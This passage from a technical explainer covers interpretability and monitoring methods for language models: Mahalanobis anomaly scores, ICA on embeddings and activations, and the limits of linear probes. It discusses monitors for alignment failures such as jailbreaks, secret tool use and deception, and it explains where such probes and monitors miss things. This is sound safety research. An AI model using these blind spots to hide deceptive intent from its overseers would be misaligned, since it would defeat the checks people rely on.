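D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ and C are the mean and covariance matrix of activations from safe text. This is the squared length of the activation after whitening. It uses nothing but means and covariances, and the rotation that they leave undetermined doesn't matter here because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

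Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions that PCA ranks last. A shift of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance along a direction with variance 1, but only 2.8 along one with variance 9. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this effect. It measures how much the activation changes from each layer to the next and divides each coordinate of that change by its usual standard deviation, ignoring covariances between coordinates. The paper reports that the most informative anomalies appear in coordinates that normally vary little.

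Since D² contains squares and products of coordinates, it can also detect some factors that a linear probe can't. The model in the earlier example stores the true answer and its own answer, which have a correlation of 0.9 when the model is right 95% of the time. If we compute the covariance from all of these activations, D² is 2/1.9 ≈ 1.05 when the model is right and 2/0.1 = 20 when it is wrong. Mahalanobis distance separates the two cases perfectly, although every linear probe is at chance. This works only because wrong answers are unusual. If the model were wrong half the time, D² would be 2 in every case.

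The main weakness of this measure is that it adds up deviations in all directions. Suppose μ and C are computed from inputs on which the rare factor is inactive. In three dimensions, the factor adds 25 to a score that averages 3, and the AUC is about 0.998. With 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, the factor still adds 25, but the score's standard deviation is about 90, and the AUC falls to 0.58. The AUC falls even though C describes the safe data perfectly in this example, because the score gives no extra weight to the factor's direction.

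In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted Mahalanobis distance to activations from about 206,000 safe examples in each of six language models. They tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks, and compared it with a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples and several other methods that used only safe data. One was a mixture of Gaussians. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This method sorted the safe data into clusters and measured how well a version of the autoencoder adapted to the nearest cluster could reconstruct a new activation. The table gives averages for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

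| Method | Labels | AUC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Sparse autoencoder with clusters | No | 0.909 | 62% |

Mahalanobis distance did much better than we would expect from the calculation for a single rare factor. Its AUC was 0.913 on LLaMA3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. In the Gaussian calculation, reaching that AUC would require a shift that adds about 180 to D², seven times as much as the factor in the example adds. The unsafe texts therefore probably differed from the safe ones in many respects at once, so we can't conclude that the method would detect harmful intent in an otherwise ordinary message.

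Going beyond a single mean and covariance helped, but not consistently. On Gemma 4, the sparse autoencoder method caught 64% of unsafe examples, the same as Mahalanobis distance. The labelled probe outperformed both by more than the methods without labels differed from each other. Chen and colleagues attribute the probe's advantage to the other methods not assuming that unsafe examples are known in advance, which is reasonable, since the probe was trained on labelled unsafe data.

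The argument for anomaly detection is strongest for kinds of failure that nobody has labelled. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the new failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance to its score raised this to 44.8%. Detection of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. But detection of secret tool use by the assistant rose only from 2.8% to 8.5%, and detection of insecure code from 0% to 1.8%.

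To see where Mahalanobis distance helped, Feng and colleagues ran PCA on the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic conversations lay along the same line, and adding the distance improved detection of them relatively little. The largest relative improvements were for insecure code and deception about tools, whose activations lay further from the line. They suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. If so, a better anomaly score on the same activations would not recover them.

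Unusual inputs can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but combining it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance lowered this to 7.6% without reducing the detection of new failures.

Methods that use more than covariance have the same problem. Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to their test and tried a simpler sparse autoencoder method, which measures an activation's distance from the centre of its cluster. Its AUC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across the six models. On the three models where the AUC was below 0.5, the method tended to rate harmless text as more suspicious than unsafe text. When they adjusted the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar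 harmless data, the AUC rose to at least 0.96 on every model.

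## What has independent component analysis found in language models?

ICA has found interpretable directions in word embeddings and in the activations of small language models. Most track particular words or short phrases, though some track broader features, such as a document's topic. ICA has also provided the clearest measurement so far of factors that are uncorrelated but dependent, although only in word embeddings.

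### Word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on the embeddings of seven languages, with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions for each. They then used translated words to pair up the axes across languages. The ICA axes matched closely, and much better than the PCA axes did. Every language had ICA axes for first names, country names, plants and meals, for example.

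ICA returned nearly the same axes for Hindi and Spanish embeddings. The axes would have been unrelated if the whitened embeddings were distributed the same way in every direction, so the embeddings must share some structure beyond their covariances. Yamagiwa and colleagues found similar agreement between English word embeddings and the activations of BERT.

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested whether people can make sense of ICA axes. They showed annotators the four highest-scoring words on an axis plus one unrelated word, and asked them to find the unrelated one. Annotators succeeded 42% of the time with ICA axes and 31% with the embedding's original coordinates, compared with 20% for guessing. Most axes have a meaning at only one end and the test covered both ends, so the success rate would be well below 100% even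 for excellent axes. When GPT-3.5 took the test, it succeeded 467 times out of 1,024 with ICA, 292 with the original coordinates and 274 with PCA.

Some components were very specific. One grouped the surnames of famous people called David, probably because the training text contained a lot of news. Multiplying two components also gave sensible results. In an embedding trained on fiction, the words with the highest product of a "sound" component and an "animals" component included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

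After their work on embeddings, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to Llama 3 in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*. They put each of 250,000 words into the same short prompt and collected the activations from layer 8. ICA gave more than 20 components for individual languages and more than 40 related to programming. Before running ICA, they used PCA to cut the activations from several thousand dimensions to 512 or 1,024. That step discards the directions with the least variance, so a factor like the rare one in the earlier three-coordinate example could be lost before ICA starts.

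### A baseline for sparse autoencoders

Most interpretability researchers first encountered ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared the two on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. GPT-4 described what each direction that either method found responded to, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

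The autoencoder's directions scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which included PCA, random directions and the original coordinates. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations, while the autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million.

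In one paper, directions with higher kurtosis tended weakly to be easier to interpret. The correlation was 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table. The paper's explanation is that interference from many other features adds up to something roughly Gaussian, so a real feature stands out by its heavy tails.

### Getting ICA to converge

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that early studies found no gain from using ICA instead of sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that these comparisons underestimated ICA because standard FastICA implementations often fail on language-model activations.

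They collected one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a 10,000-document sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text. All three models are small, and a million activations is very little data by the standards of sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public set for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Liu and Han change the usual procedure in three ways. First, they divide every activation by its length before whitening, because a few tokens produce enormous activations that would otherwise dominate the fit. Second, they relax the stopping rule. FastICA normally finishes only when every component has stopped changing, so one slow component can make a whole layer fail. When that happens, they accept the layer once 95% of its components have settled, and flag the rest as unstable. Third, if a layer also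 fails this test, they halve the number of components and start again.

The table gives the number of GPT-2's 12 layers that passed with a million activations, before any halving.

| Rule for accepting a layer | Original activations | Activations scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| Every component has settled, or failing that 95% of them | 6 | 10 |

Scaling alone raises the number of layers that converge from 2 to 8 under the strict rule, so the increase to 10 is mostly a real improvement in convergence. But convergence is weak evidence that the directions are right. After scaling, 9 layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 activations, more than with a million. A thousand points in 768 dimensions can hardly determine the true axes, so FastICA can converge to directions that reflect the sample more than the model.

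Scaling also removes one kind of dependence discussed earlier, in which a shared scale such as the intensity of a passage multiplies all the factors at once. But a factor that changes only the length of the activation disappears too. Halving the number of components can also remove factors with little variance, because it normally means keeping only the directions with the most variance, as PCA does.

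### What the components respond to

In all three models, excess kurtosis was near zero for random directions, higher for the directions of public sparse autoencoders, and highest for ICA directions. ICA directions are almost guaranteed to have high kurtosis because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. It is more interesting that the autoencoder directions are also clearly non-Gaussian, since autoencoder training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward kurtosis.

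Expert annotators then examined 150 components, 50 from each model, drawn at random from those that had converged. They labeled 142 of them, 127 with high confidence. Of the labeled components, 98 responded to a particular word, a short phrase, or a feature of spelling such as an initial letter. The other 44 tracked sentence structure, repetition, position in the document, or general subject matter.

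Liu and Han checked component labels by comparing scores on pairs of sentences. A GPT-2 component labelled "After" scored −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.) A component labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game. It scored 0.2 on a sentence about leaving before dinner that had almost the same structure.

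A second expert wrote new test sentences for all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and the other 6 partly supported. This expert knew which label was being tested, which makes agreement more likely. The audit is still good evidence that people can interpret ICA components, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they are easier to interpret than random or autoencoder directions.

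Some components are active on words about one topic throughout a sentence. One in layer 6 of GPT-2 is active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in a sentence about going to the bank, and stays near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. Autoencoder features on the bank sentence mostly peak at a single token or a very short span.

Which components are active at a word also depends on how much of the text the model has processed. One test paragraph ends by contrasting a bank with vaults and a bank of earth beside a river. GPT-2's financial components are still active at the final "bank" because the words that show it means a riverbank come afterwards.

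The two methods overlap only partly. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest autoencoder direction in the same layer. Among the audited components, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, with a median of about 0.43. The worst-matched component in each of Gemma and Qwen may be mostly noise rather than a factor that the autoencoder missed, because it had a kurtosis of 1 or less and the annotators had little confidence in its label.

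### Probing and editing with a few components

Because a direction can be easy to interpret but of little use, Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. For a concept such as "this article is world news", the sparse-probing test ranks the components by how much their averages differ between texts that fit the concept and texts that don't, then trains a linear probe on only the top few. Over eight datasets and two layers of each model, ICA did about as well as the public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA.

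A linear probe that can use every coordinate would work equally well on the full set of ICA components and the full set of principal components, because each is an invertible linear transformation of the same activation. These results therefore don't show that ICA finds information a linear probe would miss. Musil and Mareček likewise expect that applying ICA to word embeddings won't change the results of later tasks. ICA has an advantage when the probe can use only a few coordinates, because ICA concentrates a concept in fewer coordinates than PCA does.

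Liu and Han's method is a small exception. They split every component into its positive and negative parts before averaging over the tokens of a text. A factor that only widens a component's spread raises both averages, so their probe could detect some factors that an ordinary linear probe can't. They did the same with the PCA components, so this doesn't explain why ICA did better.

The editing test sets the components most associated with a class to zero and measures how much this harms a probe for that class and probes for other classes. A good edit harms only the probe for that class. ICA did better than the autoencoders when the edit removed a small or moderate number of components, but the autoencoders caught up or overtook it when the number was large. These large edits removed a large share of ICA's components but a much smaller share of the autoencoders' dictionaries. Liu and Han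 warn against relying on this test alone because its results can depend on the settings.

### Does high kurtosis favour single words?

Liu and Han also measured how much text a component depends on. They took the inputs on which it was most active and kept only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The effective receptive field is the average length of the shortest piece that keeps the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis generally had smaller receptive fields. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models, where −1 means the orderings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated.

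This is a concern for using ICA to find deceptive intent, since deception is rarely visible in a single word. The following components all come from the audit.

| Label | Model | Tokens needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 |
| Data | Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 234 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
| Study protocol | Qwen 3.5 2B | 3.5 | 46 |
| Cryptography, computer security | Gemma 2 2B | 4.4 | 5.4 |
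| Accusation of bad behavior | Gemma 2 2B | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Immigration policy discussion | Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Citation marker | Gemma 2 2B | 7.5 | 94 |

The citation marker is an exception to this tendency, and a broad factor can also have high kurtosis. For a clean yes/no factor, kurtosis depends only on how common the factor is. A value of 298 corresponds to a factor present on about 0.3% of tokens, and a topic can be that rare too.

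A more likely reason is that broad traits account for a smaller share of the variance along their directions. If a yes/no trait present on 1% of tokens accounted for 21% of the variance along a direction, and Gaussian noise accounted for the rest, that direction would have about the same kurtosis as the accusation component.

Directions with low kurtosis are harder to find. By the earlier estimate for spectral methods, N samples in n dimensions are enough to detect a direction whose kurtosis is above roughly n/√N. With a million activations, that threshold is about 0.8 for GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) and 2.3 for Gemma (2,304 dimensions). The accusation component is above the threshold, but a trait half as strong relative to the noise would not be.

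Even these thresholds are optimistic, because FastICA can need many more samples than a spectral method. The estimate also assumes independent samples, but Liu and Han's million tokens came from at most 10,000 documents. A trait that belongs to a whole document, as deceptive intent often would, therefore had far fewer separate chances to appear than a common word.

So ICA as Liu and Han use it probably favours word-level patterns over broad traits. Adding more deceptive text to the collection would help up to a point, but it could also make deception harder for ICA to find, since a yes/no trait present in about a fifth of the inputs has almost no excess kurtosis.

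Liu and Han note that ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, and they suggest trying versions that can return more. They studied only the activations that pass between layers, not what each layer adds to them.

### The dependence that ICA leaves behind

ICA makes its components as independent as a linear transformation allows, which may not be very independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured what was left. They ran ICA on 300-dimensional embeddings of about 254,000 words and calculated

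E[S_i²S_j²]

for every pair of components S_i and S_j. The components all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and the result is 1 for any pair that is independent. These are some of the values they found:

| Top words on one component | Top words on the other | E[S_i²S_j²] |
|---|---|---|
| dna, proteins, rna | acid, hydrogen, acids | 2.32 |
| blood, organs, liver | disorder, mental, symptoms | 2.12 |
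| greek, greece, athens | goddess, gods, deity | 2.00 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | beer, ale, brewing | 1.93 |
| dishes, sauce, fried | statesman, astronomer, philosopher | 0.99 |

We can read these numbers as weighted averages. Since E[S_i²] is 1, we can weight each word by S_i², which gives the most weight to words with strong scores, positive or negative. A value of 2 then means that when we weight words by their squared food scores, the average squared drink score is twice what it is over the whole vocabulary.

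Much of the dependence comes from words that belong to both components. "Ribose" and "deoxyribose" contribute most for the first pair in the table, as we might expect from sugars found in RNA and DNA. The top six words, out of a vocabulary of 254,000, account for about 5% of the excess over 1.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether dependent components are related in meaning more generally. For each of 100 components, they gave GPT-4o mini the top words of that component, of the component most dependent on it, and of a random component with little dependence on it. GPT-4o mini chose the dependent component as closer in meaning 69% of the time and the random one 27%, and chose neither in the remaining cases. With the fifth most dependent component, the gap narrowed to 56.5% versus 40.5%.

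The dependence was also somewhat useful for compressing the embeddings. Oyama and colleagues reduced them to 10 dimensions by averaging groups of components, then compared the resulting word similarities with human ratings. The correlation was 0.18 when they grouped components by their dependence and 0.12 when they grouped them at random. With principal components, the corresponding correlations were 0.13 and 0.12.

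This is direct evidence that uncorrelated but dependent factors occur in practice. However, the components are uncorrelated because whitening makes them so. If the embedding's own directions for food and drink are correlated, ICA has to tilt them slightly to remove the correlation. The experiment therefore shows that considerable dependence can remain after all the covariance is removed, but not that the embedding itself stores its factors without correlation.

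As with tone and charge, a linear probe with labels for drink could still read the drink component directly. The dependence matters more to someone who has only the food component and wants to learn about drink from it. Even then, a value of 2 may not help very much. The correlation between the two squared components is

(E[S_i²S_j²] − 1) / √((κ_i + 2)(κ_j + 2))

where κ_i and κ_j are their excess kurtoses. If both kurtoses were 20, a value of 2 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.05. The rare words that belong to both components would still stand out, but for most words the food score would reveal almost nothing about drink.

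Oyama and colleagues list their use of a single type of word embedding as a limitation, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the activations of a modern language model. The closest thing is a graph in Musil and Mareček's work on Llama 3, which links two components if they share more than a set number of words. For example, the component for musical instruments shares "Shostakovich" and "balalaika" with a Russian one.

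But the graph doesn't compare the overlap with what chance would produce. Two independent components that are each active on 1% of 250,000 words would share about 25 of them. Liu and Han have released all their fitted components, and a GPT-2 layer with all 768 components has only about 295,000 pairs, so this comparison should take fairly little compute.

### Safety-related factors

There also seems to be no published ICA study of harmful intent, deception or sycophancy in a language model. The closest results are a few components from Liu and Han's random audit, with labels such as "Accusation of bad behavior", "Sensitive identity" and "Follow, violate rules". These labels describe what a text is about, so a component that responds to accusations of lying may well not activate during a convincing lie.

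In Qwen's token embeddings, ICA finds a component labelled "Woman, Female" that is prominent for "queen" and "actress", while other components dominate for "king" and "actor". Musil and Mareček suggest using ICA to look for gender bias in word embeddings.

The choice of text limits what ICA could have found so far. Liu and Han ran their models on extracts from the Pile, so the models weren't answering a user and had no one to deceive. A search for deceptive intent would need activations from conversations in which a model deceives people, as well as many honest ones.

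Liu and Han think ICA may be especially useful for this kind of targeted analysis because refitting it on new data takes little compute. The project page for *ICA Lens* has a tutorial for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than those in the paper. Researchers would still need labelled examples of deception to check which component, if any, tracked it, and they could use the same labels to train a linear probe.

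## Do language models hold information that linear probes cannot read?

The clearest natural case of a linear probe missing information is the Othello-playing model mentioned earlier, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. In ordinary language models, linear probes can read a surprising amount, including XORs that a model has no obvious reason to store.

### Black and white in Othello

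Othello-GPT has eight layers and activations with 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal next, without any description of the board. They trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and small neural networks did well, so the developers concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

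Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of probe at the same late layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
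| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.8% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same result in their own trained copy of the model, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. With the labels "black" and "white", the accuracy of their linear probes stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With "mine" and "yours", it rose from 90.8% to 99.5% across the layers.

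An accuracy of 75% probably reflects little more than the ability to tell empty squares from occupied ones. A game starts with 60 empty squares and each move fills one, so a little under half the board is empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

The colour of a disc is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is:

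| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

As in the earlier example of wrong answers, a linear probe has almost nothing to work with if the model stores only the two parts of the XOR and both are balanced. Turns alternate, so black is to move about half the time. Ownership is roughly balanced too if the two players own similar numbers of discs. (It isn't exactly balanced, because the opponent has just moved and flipped some discs. That may be where the last percentage point or two comes from.)

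The neural network's 98.7% accuracy shows that the activations contained the colour of every disc, but a linear probe with correct labels could not read it. This blind spot would have been easy to remove, because "black" and "mine" mean the same thing on positions where black is to move. A linear probe trained only on those positions would have read the colour almost perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the directions for ownership. They added a direction to the activations, for example to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, and counted errors by comparing the model's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.7 to 0.1. An older method based on the nonlinear probe did about as well, with 0.12 errors, but needed several steps of gradient descent for each edit.

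A model does not always use the information that a linear probe can read. In the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although linear probes performed close to their best there. Linear probes could also read the board from the activations of a one-layer model they trained, but editing that board did not change the moves as it should have.

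Nanda and colleagues point out that whether a representation looks linear can depend on the label used for the probe. Suppose a model that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Emotional charge, s² − 1, is likewise a quadratic function of tone, s. A failed probe for "the model is lying" might therefore only mean that the model represents something slightly different, but a safety team may have no idea what the better label is. In Othello the better label was fairly easy to guess, since the rules are the same for both players.

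A later study of the same model looked for structure that separate linear probes leave out. Reading the whole board takes 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from smaller parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three possible contents, and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for a given square and content is

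rᵀBf

This probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each content, and it was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the ordinary probes to about the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. The learned vectors also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board.

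Once r and f are fixed, rᵀBf is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so every score still comes from a linear probe. This is therefore not another example of something linear probes miss, although the 192 separate probes did not capture how their directions relate to each other. The paper does not claim that the model itself stores the board in this form.

### XORs that nobody expected

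The earlier experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" implied that Chinchilla stored the XOR of an irrelevant word and the ending of the prompt. Samuel Marks found this hard to believe. Rohin Shah, who worked on the experiment, had suggested that neural networks might commonly compute XORs of features, and in January 2024 Marks set out to prove him wrong.

Marks used 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, and recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. Each statement has three yes/no factors: whether it starts with Alice, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. The XOR of the first two is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. Marks could think of no reason for a model to represent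 it.

Linear probes still read it almost perfectly. If the model had stored only the two factors, a linear probe could have reached at most about 75% accuracy. Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

In another test he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the plain ones. As in CCS, this removes linearly readable information about "not" itself, but linear probes could still read the XOR of "not" with Alice and the XOR of "not" with truth.

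In PCA, "not" lay along the first principal component and Alice along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. A researcher who kept only the top five components would have lost the XOR, even though a probe trained on labels detected it easily.

If this were true in general, labelled probes would miss considerably less. For instance, the model in the example of wrong answers would have a direction for wrongness that anyone with the right labels could find.

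### Does this happen in every model?

Marks first wondered whether XORs appear by chance in any deep nonlinear network. To check, he shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the general size of the weights. Linear probes could still read Alice and "not", since the same word always enters the network in the same way, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. So training seems to matter, at least for this model. Another researcher found readable XORs in small untrained networks, but only when the input repeated each factor many times.

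Other attempts were less successful. One researcher tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a company's internal model. Probes for the two factors were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR never beat 75%, a result the researcher called preliminary. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, others found an accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. We have strong evidence of the effect from one model and a few kinds of text, and weaker evidence that it is far from universal.

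There is a simple way for XORs to arise without the model having any use for them. Another researcher suggested that a model may represent one factor slightly differently depending on whether a second one is present, for instance because the same attention heads carry both. Let a and b be two factors, each +1 or −1. Suppose the model stores a along the direction u₊ when b is +1 and along u₋ when b is −1. What it stores is then

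a(u₊ + u₋)/2 + ab(u₊ − u₋)/2

The second term is the XOR of a and b, with its own direction. It vanishes only if u₊ and u₋ are exactly equal, so a little systematic interference is enough to produce it. A small term would also explain why the XOR appeared only in the lower principal components.

Shah thought some XORs are useful and others are accidental. He noted that a model might need XOR with "not", since "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. He also expected accidental XORs to fade quickly as they combine more factors. That matters for the total number of XORs, because 100 factors have 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes.

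### A new way for probes to fail

The same XOR directions can make a probe fail on new data. Suppose a is the factor we want, such as whether a statement is true, and b is something unrelated that happens to be −1 in all the training data. Suppose the activation contains

λa·u + μab·r + noise

where u and r are directions of length one at right angles. The numbers λ and μ say how strongly the model stores the factor and the XOR. In the training data ab is always −a, so the XOR is as good a clue as the factor itself. The best probe uses both, with weights λu − μr. Now b changes to +1. The XOR term reverses its sign, and apart from noise the score becomes

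a(λ² − μ²)

If the model stores both equally strongly, the score no longer depends on a and the probe performs at chance. Marks made this argument and saw that its conclusion was too strong, because real probes often generalize fairly well to new data.

Shah answered that models store basic factors more prominently than XORs. The table gives the size of this effect, calculated with λ = 2 and Gaussian noise with variance one in every direction.

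| Strength of the XOR relative to the factor | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy with b reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| One quarter | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| One half | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| Equal | 99.8% | 50% |

A weak XOR does little harm, which is consistent with Marks's XOR being among the lower components. But a stronger XOR makes the probe perform better on data like its training data and worse on other data, so an ordinary held-out test set would not reveal the problem.

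Marks trained a probe for truth only on Alice's statements, and it worked well on Bob's. When he trained one only on plain statements, it did not transfer nearly as well to negated ones. We would expect this difference if the XOR of truth and "not" is much more prominent than the XOR of truth and Alice, although he did not measure their strengths directly.

Varying b in the training data fixes this. If b is +1 in half of the examples for each value of a, the XOR has no covariance with the label and the best probe again uses u alone. But it is hard to know which factors to vary. A team that trains a deception probe only on short English conversations has held language and length constant, and probably many other factors it has not thought of.

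### Days of the week

Some factors have more than two values, and a model may arrange those values in a shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They took the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders and grouped those that pointed in similar ways. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from its directions alone and ran PCA on the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed circles.

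They also edited activations and found evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward in days and months. A circle suits this task because Monday comes again after Sunday.

The position of a day on an ideal circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If the seven days are equally common, the coordinates are uncorrelated however we rotate the axes. But they are also strongly dependent at every rotation, since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Engels and colleagues use a similar idea as a test, rotating the plane through many angles and estimating the mutual information between the two coordinates at each one. For the days of the week, the estimate never fell below 0.95 bits. If the group had been a sum of two independent factors, the estimate would have been close to zero at some angle.

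A linear probe trained with labels can still detect each day. To detect Monday, it can score each activation by how far it lies in Monday's direction. On the ideal circle, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Monday from the rest. The same method works for any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend.

A linear probe restricted to this plane cannot, however, read labels that alternate around the circle, such as whether a month is even- or odd-numbered, even though the position in the plane identifies the month exactly. The six even-numbered months are evenly spaced, so their average is the centre of the circle, and the same is true of the odd-numbered months. A polynomial probe would need terms of degree six. A real model may also store the months in other directions, so a probe on the full activation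 could do better.

### Function vectors

A more recent study, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), reports answers that a small neural network could find but a simple linear readout could not. It uses function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task. To get one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without any. Adding this vector to the activations on a new prompt often makes the model name the capital.

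He used the logit lens for the readout. A language model ends with the unembedding, a matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this matrix, after the model's usual rescaling, to activations from earlier layers, and it needs no training.

Nadaf tested steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks in each of six models, for 72 cases. He counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the logit lens if the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 cases, and only steering succeeded in 10. He then trained a neural network with one hidden layer to read the answers from the activations. As a control, he trained an identical network on shuffled answers to see how well it could do with no real link between input and answer. By this test, the first network recovered the answers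 in 5 of the 10 cases.

| Model | Task | Logit lens | Neural network | Neural network, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | First letter of a word | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | First letter of a word | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Category of a thing | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Capital of a country | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Capital of a country | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |

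The shuffled control helped show where a high score was misleading. In three of the five unrecovered cases, the task was to name an object's colour. The network ranked the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but the control did so even more often, because there are only a few common colours.

The experiment does not establish Nadaf's conclusion that the model encodes the five recovered answers nonlinearly. The neural network is nonlinear, but it also differs from the logit lens in that Nadaf trained it on the answers, while the logit lens can read only the directions that the unembedding uses. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same answers would show which difference matters, but the paper doesn't report one. Nadaf also tried a trained version of the lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate, and it closed only one of the gaps. But he trained it to match the last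 layer's activations, not to find the answers, and it cannot read arbitrary directions either.

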